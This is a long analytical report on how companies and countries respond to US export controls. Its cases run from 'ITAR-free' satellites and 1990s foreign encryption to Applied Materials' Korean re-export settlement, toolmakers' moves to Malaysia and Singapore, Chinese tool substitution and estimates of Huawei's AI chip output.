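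Alcatel also began marketing "ITAR-free" satellites in 2002. Its successor, Thales Alenia Space, continued the line, mostly for customers who wanted to launch on cheap Chinese rockets. About half a dozen of the company's satellites and payloads flew on them in a decade, according to SpaceNews, a trade newspaper. In a 2011 interview, the company's chief executive said this market averaged one satellite and one payload a year, which he did not consider significant (Via Satellite, *Thales CEO Seznec*, 2011).

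The "ITAR-free" satellites also turned out to contain parts controlled under ITAR. The label meant that they had no parts on the State Department's list, not that they had no American parts. In August 2013 SpaceNews reported that, according to Thales Alenia Space, some of its American suppliers had been misclassifying controlled parts as ordinary commercial ones since about 2000. By then the company had given up the product line, and earlier that year it had blamed the State Department for adding ever more trivial parts to the list. Whichever explanation is right, a manufacturer that removes only the controlled American parts remains exposed to its suppliers' mistakes and to changes in the list.

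The satellite case therefore supports the argument about technology-based rules for components, where substitutes were affordable and many suppliers reported losing orders. It supports the argument much less for whole satellites, the part of the story that politicians repeated. Reinsch and Benson think designing out American technology is even harder for chips, because in 2023 no country seemed able to develop chips or chipmaking tools entirely without it. They add that in this industry, that may remain true for only a few years.

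China developed its own satellite, the DFH-4, before there was a shared rule, while it could still buy from Europe and Israel. The Space Review counted more than six Chinese orders there between 1999 and early 2006. China sold the DFH-4 to Nigeria and Venezuela. When the United States moved most commercial satellites back to the EAR in 2014, it kept the ban on sending American satellite parts to China.

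### Encryption written abroad

Encryption software scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, partly so that its intelligence agencies could read foreign messages. The export versions of the Netscape and Microsoft web browsers used 40-bit keys, while Americans could get versions with 128-bit keys.

A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number. In early 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours by trying possibilities on 250 computers (Denning, 1997, *Encryption Policy and Market Trends*). A foreign bank therefore had good reason to want stronger encryption.

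Software development is cheap to relocate because it needs no factory, and a programmer in Moscow or Zurich can work from the same published mathematics as one in California. When moving costs a few million dollars, even a modest gain can justify the move. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) reports that several American companies, including RSA, PGP and Sun Microsystems, bought foreign expertise and kept it abroad, where they could ship products under looser rules.

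An American company could safely sell encryption developed abroad only if it kept its own engineers out of the work, as Sun's attempt shows. In May 1997 Sun planned to sell strong encryption from Elvis+, a company founded by former Soviet rocket scientists, according to CNNfn's *Sun may evade U.S. ban* (1997). Sun owned 10% of Elvis+ and denied that it was trying to skirt the rules, Tech Monitor reported. The Russian programmers had worked from a protocol that Sun had published two years earlier. The Commerce Department then began to examine whether Sun had also given them technical help, which would have brought the software under American control. *Sun's Delivery Of Russian Crypto Is Delayed*, a note by the law firm Steptoe, described the plan as possibly in serious trouble.

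Foreign competitors did not have this problem. Hoffman and colleagues counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States in May 1999, up from 656 in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used strong encryption. Several foreign firms advertised that they were free of American rules, as Alcatel later did with satellites. Others sold add-ons that gave an American browser 128-bit encryption, so customers could keep the browser and replace only its weak encryption.

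The losses could spread beyond encryption. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, broke into internet banking by offering stronger security than German banks could get from American browsers. Within about four years it had half of the European market for internet banking software, according to a report by US government advisers, which Hoffman and colleagues quote. By then, encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue.

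How far the controls caused the growth of foreign encryption is hard to establish. Hoffman and colleagues received part of their funding from Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned on encryption policy, and they spent only three weeks looking for new products. The count also lacks a comparison with American products after 1997. Earlier rounds of the same survey do allow one:

| Encryption products found | December 1996 | December 1997 | Increase |
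|---|---|---|---|
| American | 823 | 963 | 17% |
| Foreign | 570 | 656 | 15% |

American products were multiplying at least as fast as foreign ones while the controls were in force. The internet was creating demand everywhere, so a rising number of foreign products does not show that they replaced American ones. A count of products also does not measure sales.

Denning offers another explanation for the foreign products. Markets for encryption tended to be national because governments and banks often preferred domestic security products, whereas American companies supplied about three-quarters of the general-purpose software on foreign markets. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency found that American software still dominated world markets, although export controls might have discouraged companies from improving its security. The government's advisers concluded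 in 1998 that the gap between American and foreign controls was a serious factor in commercial success, but not the only one. They also blamed the government's campaign for "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain encryption keys, because it led foreign customers to believe that American products had a back door.

On 14 January 2000 the US government eased its encryption rules to allow most exports after a product review, but kept closer control over sales to foreign governments and countries of concern, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001). This removed most of the reason to have encryption written abroad. Foreign programmers had the necessary skills by then, and ten of the fifteen candidates for the US government's next encryption standard came from other countries.

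### RISC-V moves to Switzerland

RISC-V is an instruction set, like the one Nvidia licenses from Arm, but anyone may use it to design and sell chips without paying for a licence. American researchers developed it with support from the Pentagon. The RISC-V Foundation, which maintains the standard and controls the trademark, began in 2015 as a non-profit in Delaware. In November 2019 it announced it would move to Switzerland, according to *US-based chip-tech group moving to Switzerland over trade curb fears*, a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post. It had more than 325 members at the time, including Qualcomm, Alibaba and Huawei.

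Calista Redmond, the RISC-V Foundation's chief executive, said its work had met no restrictions so far but members were worried about "possible geopolitical disruption", The Elec reported. Members around the world had told the foundation they would be more comfortable if it were not an American organisation, and the board unanimously approved the move to Switzerland, according to Fierce Sensors' *RISC-V moves to neutral Switzerland over trade disruption*.

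The formula explains this if avoiding a risk counts as a gain. A toolmaker would need to be fairly sure of a future control before spending $400 million on a new factory. A foundation with no factory and no ownership of the technology can change its legal home at little cost, so a small risk of losing foreign members is reason enough to move.

The legal effect was also small. The EAR do not cover published information, and the RISC-V specification was already public. According to a CSET explainer, American chip controls do not cover instruction sets except in narrow circumstances. A Delaware foundation could therefore have kept publishing the standard. American companies that contribute to the standard remain under American law wherever the foundation is registered.

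The House Select Committee on China warned the Commerce Department in November 2023 that RISC-V could undermine the controls by helping China to design its own chips. In September 2025 Senator Mark Warner wrote to BIS that Chinese firms held nearly half the seats on the RISC-V foundation's board. Two of those firms, Huawei and Phytium, were on the Entity List. He urged BIS to consider using its power over "deemed exports", the sharing of controlled technology with foreign nationals, when American firms contribute to projects that such companies help to govern (Office of Senator Warner, 2025). Such a rule would apply to an engineer in California even though the foundation is based in Switzerland. It could slow future American contributions, but Chinese designers would keep everything the foundation has already published.

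## Have American toolmakers moved production because of the controls?

Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, the three largest American toolmakers, have all opened big factories in Malaysia or Singapore since 2020. Despite the timing, most of the evidence suggests that they moved to be near customers and lower their costs rather than to escape the controls. The clearest exception is a plant in South Korea, where Applied Materials finished machines for one restricted customer in China.

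### What the companies built

Lam chose a site in Penang, Malaysia, in February 2020, according to SEMI's *Spotlight on Lam Research Expanding Global Capacity* (2020). The original plan was for 700,000 square feet and about 350 jobs, according to Evertiq's *Lam Research to expand global footprint*. When the factory opened in August 2021, it covered 800,000 square feet, and Lam expected to employ about 600 people there by the end of the year, Malay Mail (2021) reported. MIDA, Malaysia's investment agency, puts the cost at $225 million.

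*Lam Research Is Outsourcing More Than 1/3 Of Their Manufacturing To Malaysia*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates from company and property records that the Malaysian factory increased Lam's manufacturing and warehouse space by nearly 50%. That would put about a third of the total in Malaysia. SemiAnalysis expected Malaysia's share of production to be higher, because Lam uses some of its other new buildings partly for logistics.

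Applied Materials has operated in Singapore for 35 years. In December 2022 it announced "Singapore 2030", an eight-year expansion plan there (Applied Materials, 2022). The main project was a 700,000-square-foot factory in the Tampines district, which was expected to open in 2024 (Siew, 2022, *Applied Materials to open S$600 million factory in Singapore, doubling manufacturing footprint*). The company officially opened the $500 million campus in June 2026, when the campus was already producing in volume. According to Applied Materials (2026), the campus more than doubles the company's advanced cleanroom capacity in Singapore and will add about 1,000 jobs over the next few years.

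The company's wider workforce in Singapore has grown faster than that. Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB) put it at just over 2,500 in *US chip gear giant Applied Materials to double Singapore manufacturing*. Subhani (2026) reports in *US chip equipment giant Applied Materials to grow S'pore workforce past 5,000* that it will pass 5,000 by the end of 2026.

KLA opened a sales office in Singapore in 1996 and began manufacturing there in 2006, according to EDB's *Semiconductor firm KLA opens new Singapore plant*. In October 2024 it completed the first 200,000 square feet of a $200 million expansion (KLA, 2024). A second building opened in November 2026, making the site in the Ang Mo Kio district KLA's largest manufacturing site in the world. The company expects to add 400 jobs, according to CNA's *US semicon equipment maker KLA expands Singapore presence, 400 new jobs expected* (2026).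 It is also planning the next phase, according to Evertiq's *KLA opens second new building in Singapore and plans more* (2026).

### The engineers who left China

The controls affected staff more quickly and obviously. Han and Ke report in *Major US fab toolmakers withdrawing staff from China plants* that the three toolmakers began withdrawing engineers from Chinese chip plants on 12 October to comply with the October 2022 rules, which also restricted the work of US persons.

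Over the following months, many of the companies' non-Chinese employees in China could either go home or take a post in South-East Asia, according to people familiar with the moves cited in Free Malaysia Today's *US chip toolmakers eye Southeast Asia as China business shrinks* (2023), a Nikkei Asia report. All three companies kept operations in China, but they had less work for foreign staff there because China's share of their revenue had dropped from nearly 30% to between 20% and 24%.

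Lam also briefly linked its Malaysian factory to the controls. In December 2022 Mike Snell, a vice-president, said the controls had forced Lam to scale down in China and that it would transfer more production processes to Penang. A spokesman then clarified that the expansion was also part of an earlier plan for Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US semiconductor company to transfer more operations to Malaysia* (2022). It is unclear how much production Lam had in China to transfer, because the article lists its other manufacturing sites as Austria, South Korea and the United States, but not China. In any case, moving work from China to Malaysia does not take production out of the United States.

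### What do the 2025 trade figures show?

Nikkei Asia's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia amid supply chain* analysed Chinese customs records of chipmaking tool imports, grouped by the country that shipped them. The 2024 figures below are calculated from the changes it reported.

| Shipped to China from | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | about $4.9 billion | $5.7 billion | up 17% |
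| Malaysia | less than $1.7 billion | $3.4 billion | more than doubled |
| United States | about $3 billion | about $2 billion | down 34% |

Shipments from Singapore and Malaysia rose by at least $2.5 billion, while those from the United States fell by about $1 billion. Even if all the lost American shipments had moved there, those shipments would account for at most two-fifths of the increase. The rest must be additional sales. Charles Shi, an analyst at the investment bank Needham, told Nikkei Asia that the toolmakers had expanded in the region to serve customers outside the United States, and that demand for Lam's machines exceeded what its American factories could supply.

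Tariffs may explain the American decline better than export controls do. In 2025 China answered new American tariffs with tariffs on American goods, which gave Chinese factories a reason to prefer the same machine made in Penang. The export controls had become a weaker reason to do so, because in December 2024 BIS extended them to many tools made in Malaysia and Singapore.

The three toolmakers' revenue from China came to nearly $19 billion in their 2025 financial years, more than 30% of each company's sales. Shipments from all three countries add up to only about $11 billion, and some of those machines came from other companies, such as the Dutch toolmaker ASM International, which has a factory in Singapore.

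The two sets of figures measure different things. Customs officers record where a machine came from, while a company reports what its customers in China paid, wherever it made the product. Applied Materials also has factories in Israel and Taiwan, and KLA has several in Europe. Revenue includes maintenance and software, which may not pass through customs as machines. When a company ships to its own Chinese subsidiary, the declared value can be lower than the price the final customer pays. The periods also differ, since Lam and KLA end their financial years in June and Applied in October.

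The gap is weak evidence that the companies have spread their production, though Nikkei Asia reads it as a sign of how well they have done so. A toolmaker with all its factories in Texas could earn more in China than customs recorded if it sold enough maintenance there. The figures by country of shipment are better evidence that production has spread, but they don't show why.

### Testing the cause

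Barbe and Hunt examined this question in a 2022 CSET brief on toolmakers, before the October 2022 rules existed. They first used annual reports to measure factory space at Applied Materials and KLA. (Lam does not publish the figures.) Between 2005 and 2020, the share of that space outside the United States rose from 13% to 40% at Applied and from zero to 67% at KLA. Applied said on its website that about half of its production took place in Singapore.

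Barbe and Hunt also examined United Nations trade data, which list each export under the country where it was made. Singapore's exports of chipmaking tools grew between 2015 and 2020, but its share of the world total did not. In 2020 the United States was still tied with Japan as the largest exporter. These results are compatible with the floor-space findings, because floor space does not measure output and a new factory takes years to affect exports.

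Finally, they collected public statements by the three companies and Teradyne, an American maker of chip-testing machines, about why they had gone abroad. The companies gave commercial reasons, such as being close to customers, and none mentioned trade tensions. Barbe and Hunt warned that such statements are self-serving and that a company might not admit to avoiding restrictions. An admission would invite BIS to extend the rules.

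Other remarks suggest that the companies knew their foreign factories gave them some protection from the controls. When the United States tightened its rules on sales to military users in 2020, KLA's finance chief told investors that the change would not affect most of the business because KLA made most of its products abroad. Lam's finance chief said the company could move work between countries over time if it needed to.

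Toolmakers also have strong commercial reasons to move, apart from the controls. Asia provides more than 80% of Applied's revenue (Lim, 2026, *Applied Materials boosts Singapore manufacturing operations with US$500 million campus*), and many chipmaking machines are large and expensive to ship. Lam's chief executive, Tim Archer, said that Malaysia was closer to customers and cheaper, and that Lam's suppliers were moving there too. Lower wages can account for only a small part of the saving. SemiAnalysis points out that labour is a tiny share of the cost, since about 600 workers in Penang would make billions of dollars' worth of equipment a year. Cheaper parts and operations probably matter more.

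The role of tax is harder to assess. Applied Materials cited strong government support as a reason for choosing Singapore, but its statements do not show how much that support was worth. KLA's founder said the company chose Israel for an earlier site because of the engineers there, even though other places had offered much better tax deals.

The timing of the decisions also counts against export controls as the main cause.

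| Investment | Date of decision or announcement | Controls on Chinese chipmaking by then | Company's stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| KLA's first factory in Singapore | Production began in 2006 | Few | Nearness to customers |
| Lam in Penang | February 2020 | Entity List entries for a few companies, including Huawei | Customers, suppliers, lower costs |
| Applied in Tampines | December 2022 | SMIC's Entity List entry and the October 2022 rules | Demand for AI chips, skilled workers, infrastructure |

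The Tampines campus is the hardest case to judge. Applied announced it eleven weeks after the October 2022 rules, which is very little time to plan a factory of that size. But the company had been preparing for restrictions on Chinese customers since early 2020, so the risk could have influenced its plans well before the rules came out.

The stronger evidence comes from after December 2024, when American rules began to cover many tools made in Singapore. If the toolmakers had expanded there mainly to escape the rules, they should then have lost interest. KLA finished its second building and began planning another phase almost two years later, and Applied kept hiring. Some of this construction was too far along to cancel, but that cannot explain KLA's new plans.

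The controls may still have affected how the companies divided their growth between countries. Applied nearly doubled its worldwide manufacturing capacity over several years, so it could expand in Singapore without closing any American factory. It spent $500 million on one campus in Singapore, compared with a little over $400 million on all its American equipment manufacturing over five years. SemiAnalysis reported that Applied was finalising a $2.4 billion expansion near Austin, Texas, but this seems not to have gone ahead on that scale. Cost and customers could explain the choice of Singapore even without export controls.

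### Applied Materials' detour through South Korea

In one case, a company's internal messages establish its motive. BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* describes how Applied changed its production of ion implanters, the machines that implant atoms in a wafer. Applied built the main modules in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and shipped them directly to customers. An enclosure and an automation unit came separately from Singapore.

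In spring 2020 trade compliance staff at Applied Materials began discussing a "dual-build" process, in which the company would start building implanters in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and finish them in South Korea. They were preparing in case SMIC and other Chinese customers came under restrictions on military users. On 25 September BIS told Applied that it needed a licence to send SMIC certain tools, including the implanters. The next day a manager told staff to go into "hyper drive" on Korea. BIS put SMIC on the Entity List in December, which extended the licence requirement to everything subject to American export rules.

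Applied requested licences to keep shipping from Massachusetts but did not wait for them. It feared that SMIC would turn to foreign competitors. Applied valued its implanter sales to SMIC at $112 million to $150 million a year, and losing all of SMIC's business would have cost it more than $1 billion a year.

After SMIC placed an order, workers in Gloucester partly built the modules and sent them to Applied's Korean subsidiary, along with nearly all the parts needed to finish them. The Korean plant had previously refurbished used implanters, so Applied only had to expand it and buy some testing equipment. Employees and a local contractor completed the assembly and tests, and the subsidiary shipped the modules to China. Some modules needed no work in Korea and stayed in storage there until the rest were ready.

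Applied sent 54 machines to SMIC this way between March 2021 and June 2022 and attempted two more shipments. BIS charged these as 56 violations, covering about $126 million of goods. The company kept supplying every other customer from Gloucester and expanded the factory there, so cheaper labour or nearness to customers cannot have been the reason for sending SMIC's machines through Korea.

Applied's compliance staff believed that enough work in Korea would "substantially transform" the modules and make them Korean products. They judged this with a checklist that gave great weight to hours of labour. As a foreign product, a machine would need an American licence only if the de minimis or foreign direct product rule covered it, and the staff concluded that neither did. When a machine passed the checklist, they manually overrode the company's automatic blocks on shipments to SMIC.

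BIS rejected the argument that substantial transformation in Korea had made the machines foreign. The United States uses that test in customs law to decide where an import comes from, but it does not appear in the EAR. In BIS's view the machines were American from the start, because Applied began building them in Massachusetts for SMIC and supplied almost all the parts from there. Assembly and testing in Korea did not change that, however many hours they took. The de minimis rule did not apply either, because BIS found that the American parts had not been built into a foreign product.

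Applied admitted the conduct and agreed to pay about $252 million, the legal maximum. BIS noted that the compliance employees and senior executives responsible no longer work for the company. Applied must also carry out two audits, and BIS can bar it from American exports for three years if it fails to pay or to complete the audits. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026) reports that the Justice Department and the securities regulator closed their investigations without action.

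The law firm describes the Korean route as an attempt to bypass the controls, while BIS's order attributes it to a "misunderstanding" of the rules. Both can be true, since Applied clearly wanted to keep selling without a licence and may have believed it had found a legal way to do so.

A fine of this size changes the calculation for other companies. Suppose a toolmaker earns a 30% margin on unlicensed sales and risks a fine of twice their value. The sales lose money on average once the chance of that fine exceeds 15%:

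30% ÷ 200% = 15%

However, Applied was trying to keep a customer worth over $1 billion a year, so it had more at stake than the profit on 54 machines. The threat of losing the right to export probably deters a company in that position more than the fine does.

### What would a fuller move achieve?

The Korean case shows that a company cannot escape the rules by moving only the last stage of assembly, but not that every machine an American company makes abroad counts as American. BIS based its decision partly on the Korean work using little or nothing from outside the United States, and it did not say how many foreign parts would have changed the outcome. BIS accepted that the enclosures and automation units from Singapore were foreign-made and outside its rules, even though SMIC installed them on the same machines.

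A factory that buys most of its parts in Asia is therefore in a much better position than Applied's Korean plant. Lam has encouraged its suppliers to follow it to Malaysia, which could over time reduce the share of American parts in the machines it builds there. Those machines would still have to pass the tests for foreign products, which have covered far more sales since December 2024.

The table compares three kinds of move for an implanter like the ones in the Korean case, assuming the implanter is on the longer list of controlled tools but not the short list of advanced ones. The "ordinary" buyer is on the Entity List without a footnote and makes only older chips.

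| What the toolmaker moves | Licence to sell to an ordinary listed buyer? | Licence to sell to a SMIC subsidiary with a footnote 5 mark? |
|---|---|---|
| Final assembly, with parts sent from the United States | Yes | Yes |
| Manufacturing to Malaysia, with less than 25% controlled American content | Generally no | Yes |
| Manufacturing and headquarters to Malaysia, with no American parts | Generally no | Yes, if it contains a chip made with American equipment |

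A real factory in Malaysia thus mainly helps a toolmaker supply listed companies whose entries BIS has not marked with a footnote. BIS could remove that advantage by adding one, and the MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would further tighten the controls on leading Chinese chipmakers. For sales to Chinese buyers that are not on the list and make only older chips, moving production often gains nothing, because many of the machines they want can be shipped from the United States without a licence. Most of the tools Applied sold to SMIC from 2016 to 2020 didn't need a licence either.

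To gain more, a toolmaker would have to move its headquarters as well as its factories to a country with an exemption, such as Japan, whose own controls would then apply to many of its sales instead. It would also have to do without the American engineers whose work the US-persons rule restricts. None of the three companies has done this, and two are building new research sites in the United States. Applied is opening a research centre in Silicon Valley that it expects to cost about $5 billion over time. Lam began building a laboratory in Oregon in August 2026, the first step in a $3 billion expansion of its laboratories worldwide, according to Evertiq's *Lam Research breaks ground on new Oregon lab* (2026). As long as the companies develop their machines in the United States, the factories in Penang and Singapore will depend on American technology, and BIS will have grounds to control what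 they ship.

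## Do Chinese buyers turn to other suppliers?

A Chinese company that loses an American supplier can buy from another foreign country, buy from a Chinese firm, or temporarily use goods it stockpiled before the rule took effect. The workable options depend on the product. Japan and the Netherlands sell many kinds of chipmaking tools that compete with American ones. Nvidia's best AI chips have no lawful foreign replacement because the foundries that could make one use American equipment, so Chinese buyers depend on Huawei and other domestic designers.

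### Buying before the rule takes effect

Buyers usually have time to stockpile before export controls take effect, because Washington negotiates with its allies first and newspapers report the talks. Rhodium Group reports that Huawei and other Chinese designers began stockpiling HBM in early 2024, and the December 2024 rule then gave suppliers a month before they had to comply. According to Wccftech's *China's AI accelerator industry is nothing without access to foreign HBM*, Samsung alone reportedly shipped 11.4 million stacks to China. That would be enough for about 1.4 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, if each uses eight stacks.

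Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could build about 430,000 more 910Cs in 2026 with what remained of the Samsung memory stockpile and the HBM smuggled in 2025. It assumes in its model that Huawei will have none of this memory left after that.

Chinese factories bought more advanced lithography machines while they still could. Between early 2022 and early 2024, the average price of the lithography machines that China imported rose by more than 200%, according to Rhodium Group, while ASML's average price worldwide for machines other than EUV rose by about 20%. Ordinary price rises therefore explain at most a tenth of the increase in China, most of which came from the switch to more advanced models. The trend peaked in the second half of 2023 and was strongest in Shanghai, where SMIC makes its most advanced chips, and Shenzhen, where Huawei was building a network of factories.

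Stored machines still need spare parts and maintenance. One industry executive told Nikkei Asia that Chinese chipmakers were taking consumable parts out of some machines to repair others.

Stockpiling also makes trade figures hard to interpret. If a factory buys three years' worth of machines from Japan or the Netherlands in one year, the jump in imports looks like a lasting switch to a new supplier, even if the factory buys nothing the year after.

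### Tools from Japan and the Netherlands

From 2020 to 2025 China imported more than $42 billion of chipmaking tools from Japan and $35 billion from the Netherlands, according to Nikkei Asia's analysis of customs records. Direct imports from the United States were about $2 billion in 2025, the lowest since 2017. That figure excludes American machines shipped from South-East Asia. China provided 29% of ASML's revenue in 2025 and more than 40% of Tokyo Electron's in its 2025 financial year.

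These totals do not show how much American controls contributed to the Japanese and Dutch sales. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) tried to isolate the effect in *Throwing sand in the chips*, a European Commission working paper. They compared exports to China of products that the United States had restricted with exports of other products and exports to other destinations. Their monthly trade data covered 32 categories of chips, tools and materials from January 2017 to August 2024.

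| Exports to China | Estimated effect of the American controls |
|---|---|
| Chips from the United States | down 21% |
| Tools from the United States | no significant change |
| Tools from other countries, on average | up 66%, or about $11.5 billion above the earlier yearly average |
| Tools from the European Union | up 139% |
| Tools from Japan | up 65% |

The increase in tool exports to China appeared about eight months after a new control and persisted. Bonnet and colleagues found significant increases for the European Union, Japan and Singapore, in a group that also included South Korea, Malaysia and Taiwan. Taiwan's exports of both tools and chips to China fell. Chip exports from other countries rose at first and then declined, which fits the idea that foreign sellers could not replace the restricted chips for long.

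If Dutch and Japanese firms had mainly taken over orders that American firms lost, American tool exports should have fallen, but they did not fall significantly. Much of the increase must therefore have been new demand. China was building many factories for older chips in these years, which foreign toolmakers gave as the reason for their sales, and other buyers were stockpiling. The statistical method allows for changes in China's overall trade and in worldwide demand for each product, but it cannot separate the effect of the controls from that of a simultaneous Chinese boom in this one product. The 66% is therefore best read as an upper estimate of what the controls caused.

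The data also end before December 2024, when BIS extended its rules to many foreign-made tools. They cover a period when Japanese and Dutch toolmakers often faced looser limits than American ones.

In an earlier case, other foreign suppliers did not make up for the loss of American goods. In 2007 the United States restricted exports to China of goods with both civilian and military uses. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, found that affected Chinese firms' imports of the controlled goods fell by about 90% from the United States and by 55% from the whole world. One likely reason is that BIS had reviewed which goods China could get elsewhere, and dropped some products as a result, before it settled the list. The chipmaking controls include types of tools that Japan and the Netherlands also sell, so Chinese buyers had more room to substitute.

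### How good are Chinese tools?

Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, had revenue of 6.05 billion yuan in 2020. Nikkei Asia reports that it took in 27.14 billion yuan, about $4 billion, in the first nine months of 2025. Between 2020 and 2025, revenue more than quintupled at AMEC, which is strongest in etching, and grew thirteenfold at Piotech, which makes deposition machines. The three big American toolmakers together still sold far more in China than Naura did.

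Chinese chipmakers were buying more tools overall, so a supplier's revenue could grow without a gain in market share. Progress also differs widely by type of tool.

| Type of tool | Chinese suppliers | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Deposition and etching | Naura, AMEC, Piotech | Large sales and notable progress, but well behind the leading edge in late 2024 |
| Cleaning | Naura, ACM Research | Established suppliers with record sales |
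| Inspection and measurement | Skyverse, Jingce Electron, Raintree | A weak spot for advanced chips |
| Lithography | No commercially competitive supplier | ASML, Canon and Nikon are the only viable makers |

A chip factory needs every type of machine, so one missing type can hold back a production line that otherwise uses Chinese equipment. An executive at a Taiwanese toolmaker told Nikkei Asia that there is now a Chinese version of every foreign tool, material and component he could think of, though it may be less durable, reliable or capable. Chinese factories therefore try out local suppliers while buying foreign machines for as long as they can.

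Chinese toolmakers also show signs of strain. Charles Shi, the Needham analyst, sees their profit margins falling as they undercut one another's prices. Many of their machines also contain foreign parts. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce Department official, points out that Chinese toolmakers on the Entity List cannot get American components but can replace many of them with European and Japanese ones. A machine made in China may therefore still depend on component suppliers in third countries.

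### The six weeks without American design software

In late May 2025 BIS told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA that they needed licences to sell chip design software to China. It withdrew the requirement in early July as part of a trade agreement with Beijing. The episode is a rare test of how Chinese chip designers respond to losing their three main software suppliers at once.

The interruption lasted only a few weeks, which was too short to show much about whether Chinese buyers would switch suppliers. A company in the middle of a chip design cannot easily change its design software, because the foundry supplies it with models and checking rules that the foundry has tested with particular programs. Switching means repeating much of that work, and a mistake may not be discovered until the finished chips fail months later. Since existing licence keys still worked, it made sense for companies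 to wait, and perhaps to try a Chinese program on their next, simpler chip.

The obvious beneficiary was Empyrean, which Rhodium Group describes as the most prominent Chinese developer of this software apart from Huawei. It is hard to tell how many sales, if any, Empyrean won because of the halt, since BIS had put the company on the Entity List in December 2024 and Chinese customers already had political reasons to support it. The halt probably had a more lasting effect on expectations. Before May 2025, a Chinese designer with no military customers could assume that the software would stay available. Afterwards, it had a reason to pay for a second supplier even if the American product was better.

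### How many AI chips can Huawei make?

Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ by a factor of four. Several appear in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis by McGuire for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

| Source of the estimate | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, for all of China | 200,000 | |
| SemiAnalysis, finished chips | 200,000–300,000 | |
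| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 300,000–400,000 | 600,000 (910C only) |
| McGuire, middle case | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

The 2026 figure from people familiar with the plans comes from a Bloomberg report, relayed in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. The same report mentions up to 1.6 million dies. A 910C contains two dies, so a count of dies can be twice the count of chips, and some of the public confusion comes from mixing the two.

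Later evidence favours the higher estimates for 2025. Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI processors that year, or 41% of the Chinese market, according to figures from the research firm IDC in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. The Commerce Department's estimate of 200,000 for the whole country is hard to reconcile with that figure unless it excluded weaker chips and those built around dies from Taiwan. McGuire had assumed 800,000, a deliberately high figure about double the highest public estimate, and this is now Epoch AI's central estimate.

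His main conclusion survives the higher numbers, because Huawei's chips are also much weaker than Nvidia's. Epoch AI converts Huawei's 1.5 million chips for 2026 into 880,000 H100 equivalents, and Nvidia's 5.9 million into 23 million:

880,000 ÷ 23,000,000 ≈ 3.8%

Even at the extremes of the ranges, Huawei's share would reach only 6%. This figure compares theoretical speed, and the real gap is probably wider because Huawei's software is less mature. But Huawei is only one Chinese designer, and China does not need to match Nvidia's worldwide output to serve its own users. In *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, Chinese analyst Chen Jing argues that chips from Huawei and its competitor Cambricon can already handle many of the tasks involved in running trained models.

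### Memory, yield and lithography

Most analysts now see memory as Huawei's tightest limit. Epoch AI reconstructs the 2026 output from the memory available for each model:

| Chips in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|
| 750,000 Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that is not HBM, probably from the Chinese firm CXMT |
| 430,000 Ascend 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| 240,000 Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, another Chinese firm |
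| 80,000 Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM |

On these figures, Chinese HBM goes into only 16% of Huawei's chips, and foreign HBM into about a third. Huawei has designed around the shortage for half of its output. The 950PR is specialised for processing a user's prompt, a stage that requires a lot of arithmetic but moves relatively little data to and from memory, so slower memory reduces performance less.

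Chinese HBM remains the least certain part of the calculation. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year*, reported in late November that no Chinese manufacturer yet had HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reported that in September Huawei brought the training version of its next chip forward by three quarters but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand. Epoch AI expects that Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028 if it had to rely on Chinese HBM alone.

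Analysts disagree more about the processors. McGuire noticed that the Ascend 950 has a lower TPP than its predecessor, the 910C, and took this as a sign that SMIC was struggling to make powerful chips and that most earlier dies had come from TSMC. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* is more optimistic about SMIC. It estimates that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month for 7-nanometre and finer chips at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and calculates that Huawei's AI chips need at most 20,000 of these. This advanced capacity is a small part of SMIC's total. The 60,000 wafers estimated for 2026 equal about 135,000 of the smaller eight-inch wafers that the industry usually uses to measure capacity, or 12% of the 1.12 million that SMIC reported as its total monthly capacity at the end of September 2026.

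Capacity counts wafers, and what matters to Huawei is how many good dies each wafer yields. If defects fall at random, the share of good dies is roughly:

Yield = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)

If SMIC's process left 0.2 defects per square centimetre, an invented figure, the yield would be about 26% for a die of 665 square millimetres, the size in the 910C, and about 45% for one of 400 square millimetres, the size in the 950. Epoch AI thinks Huawei made the dies smaller to get a higher yield, which would explain the drop in TPP that McGuire noticed. Both accounts imply that SMIC cannot yet make very large dies economically.

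Slow production adds to the cost. SMIC and its packaging partners take around eight months to produce a finished Ascend processor, compared with about three months at TSMC for similar technology, according to JP Morgan estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

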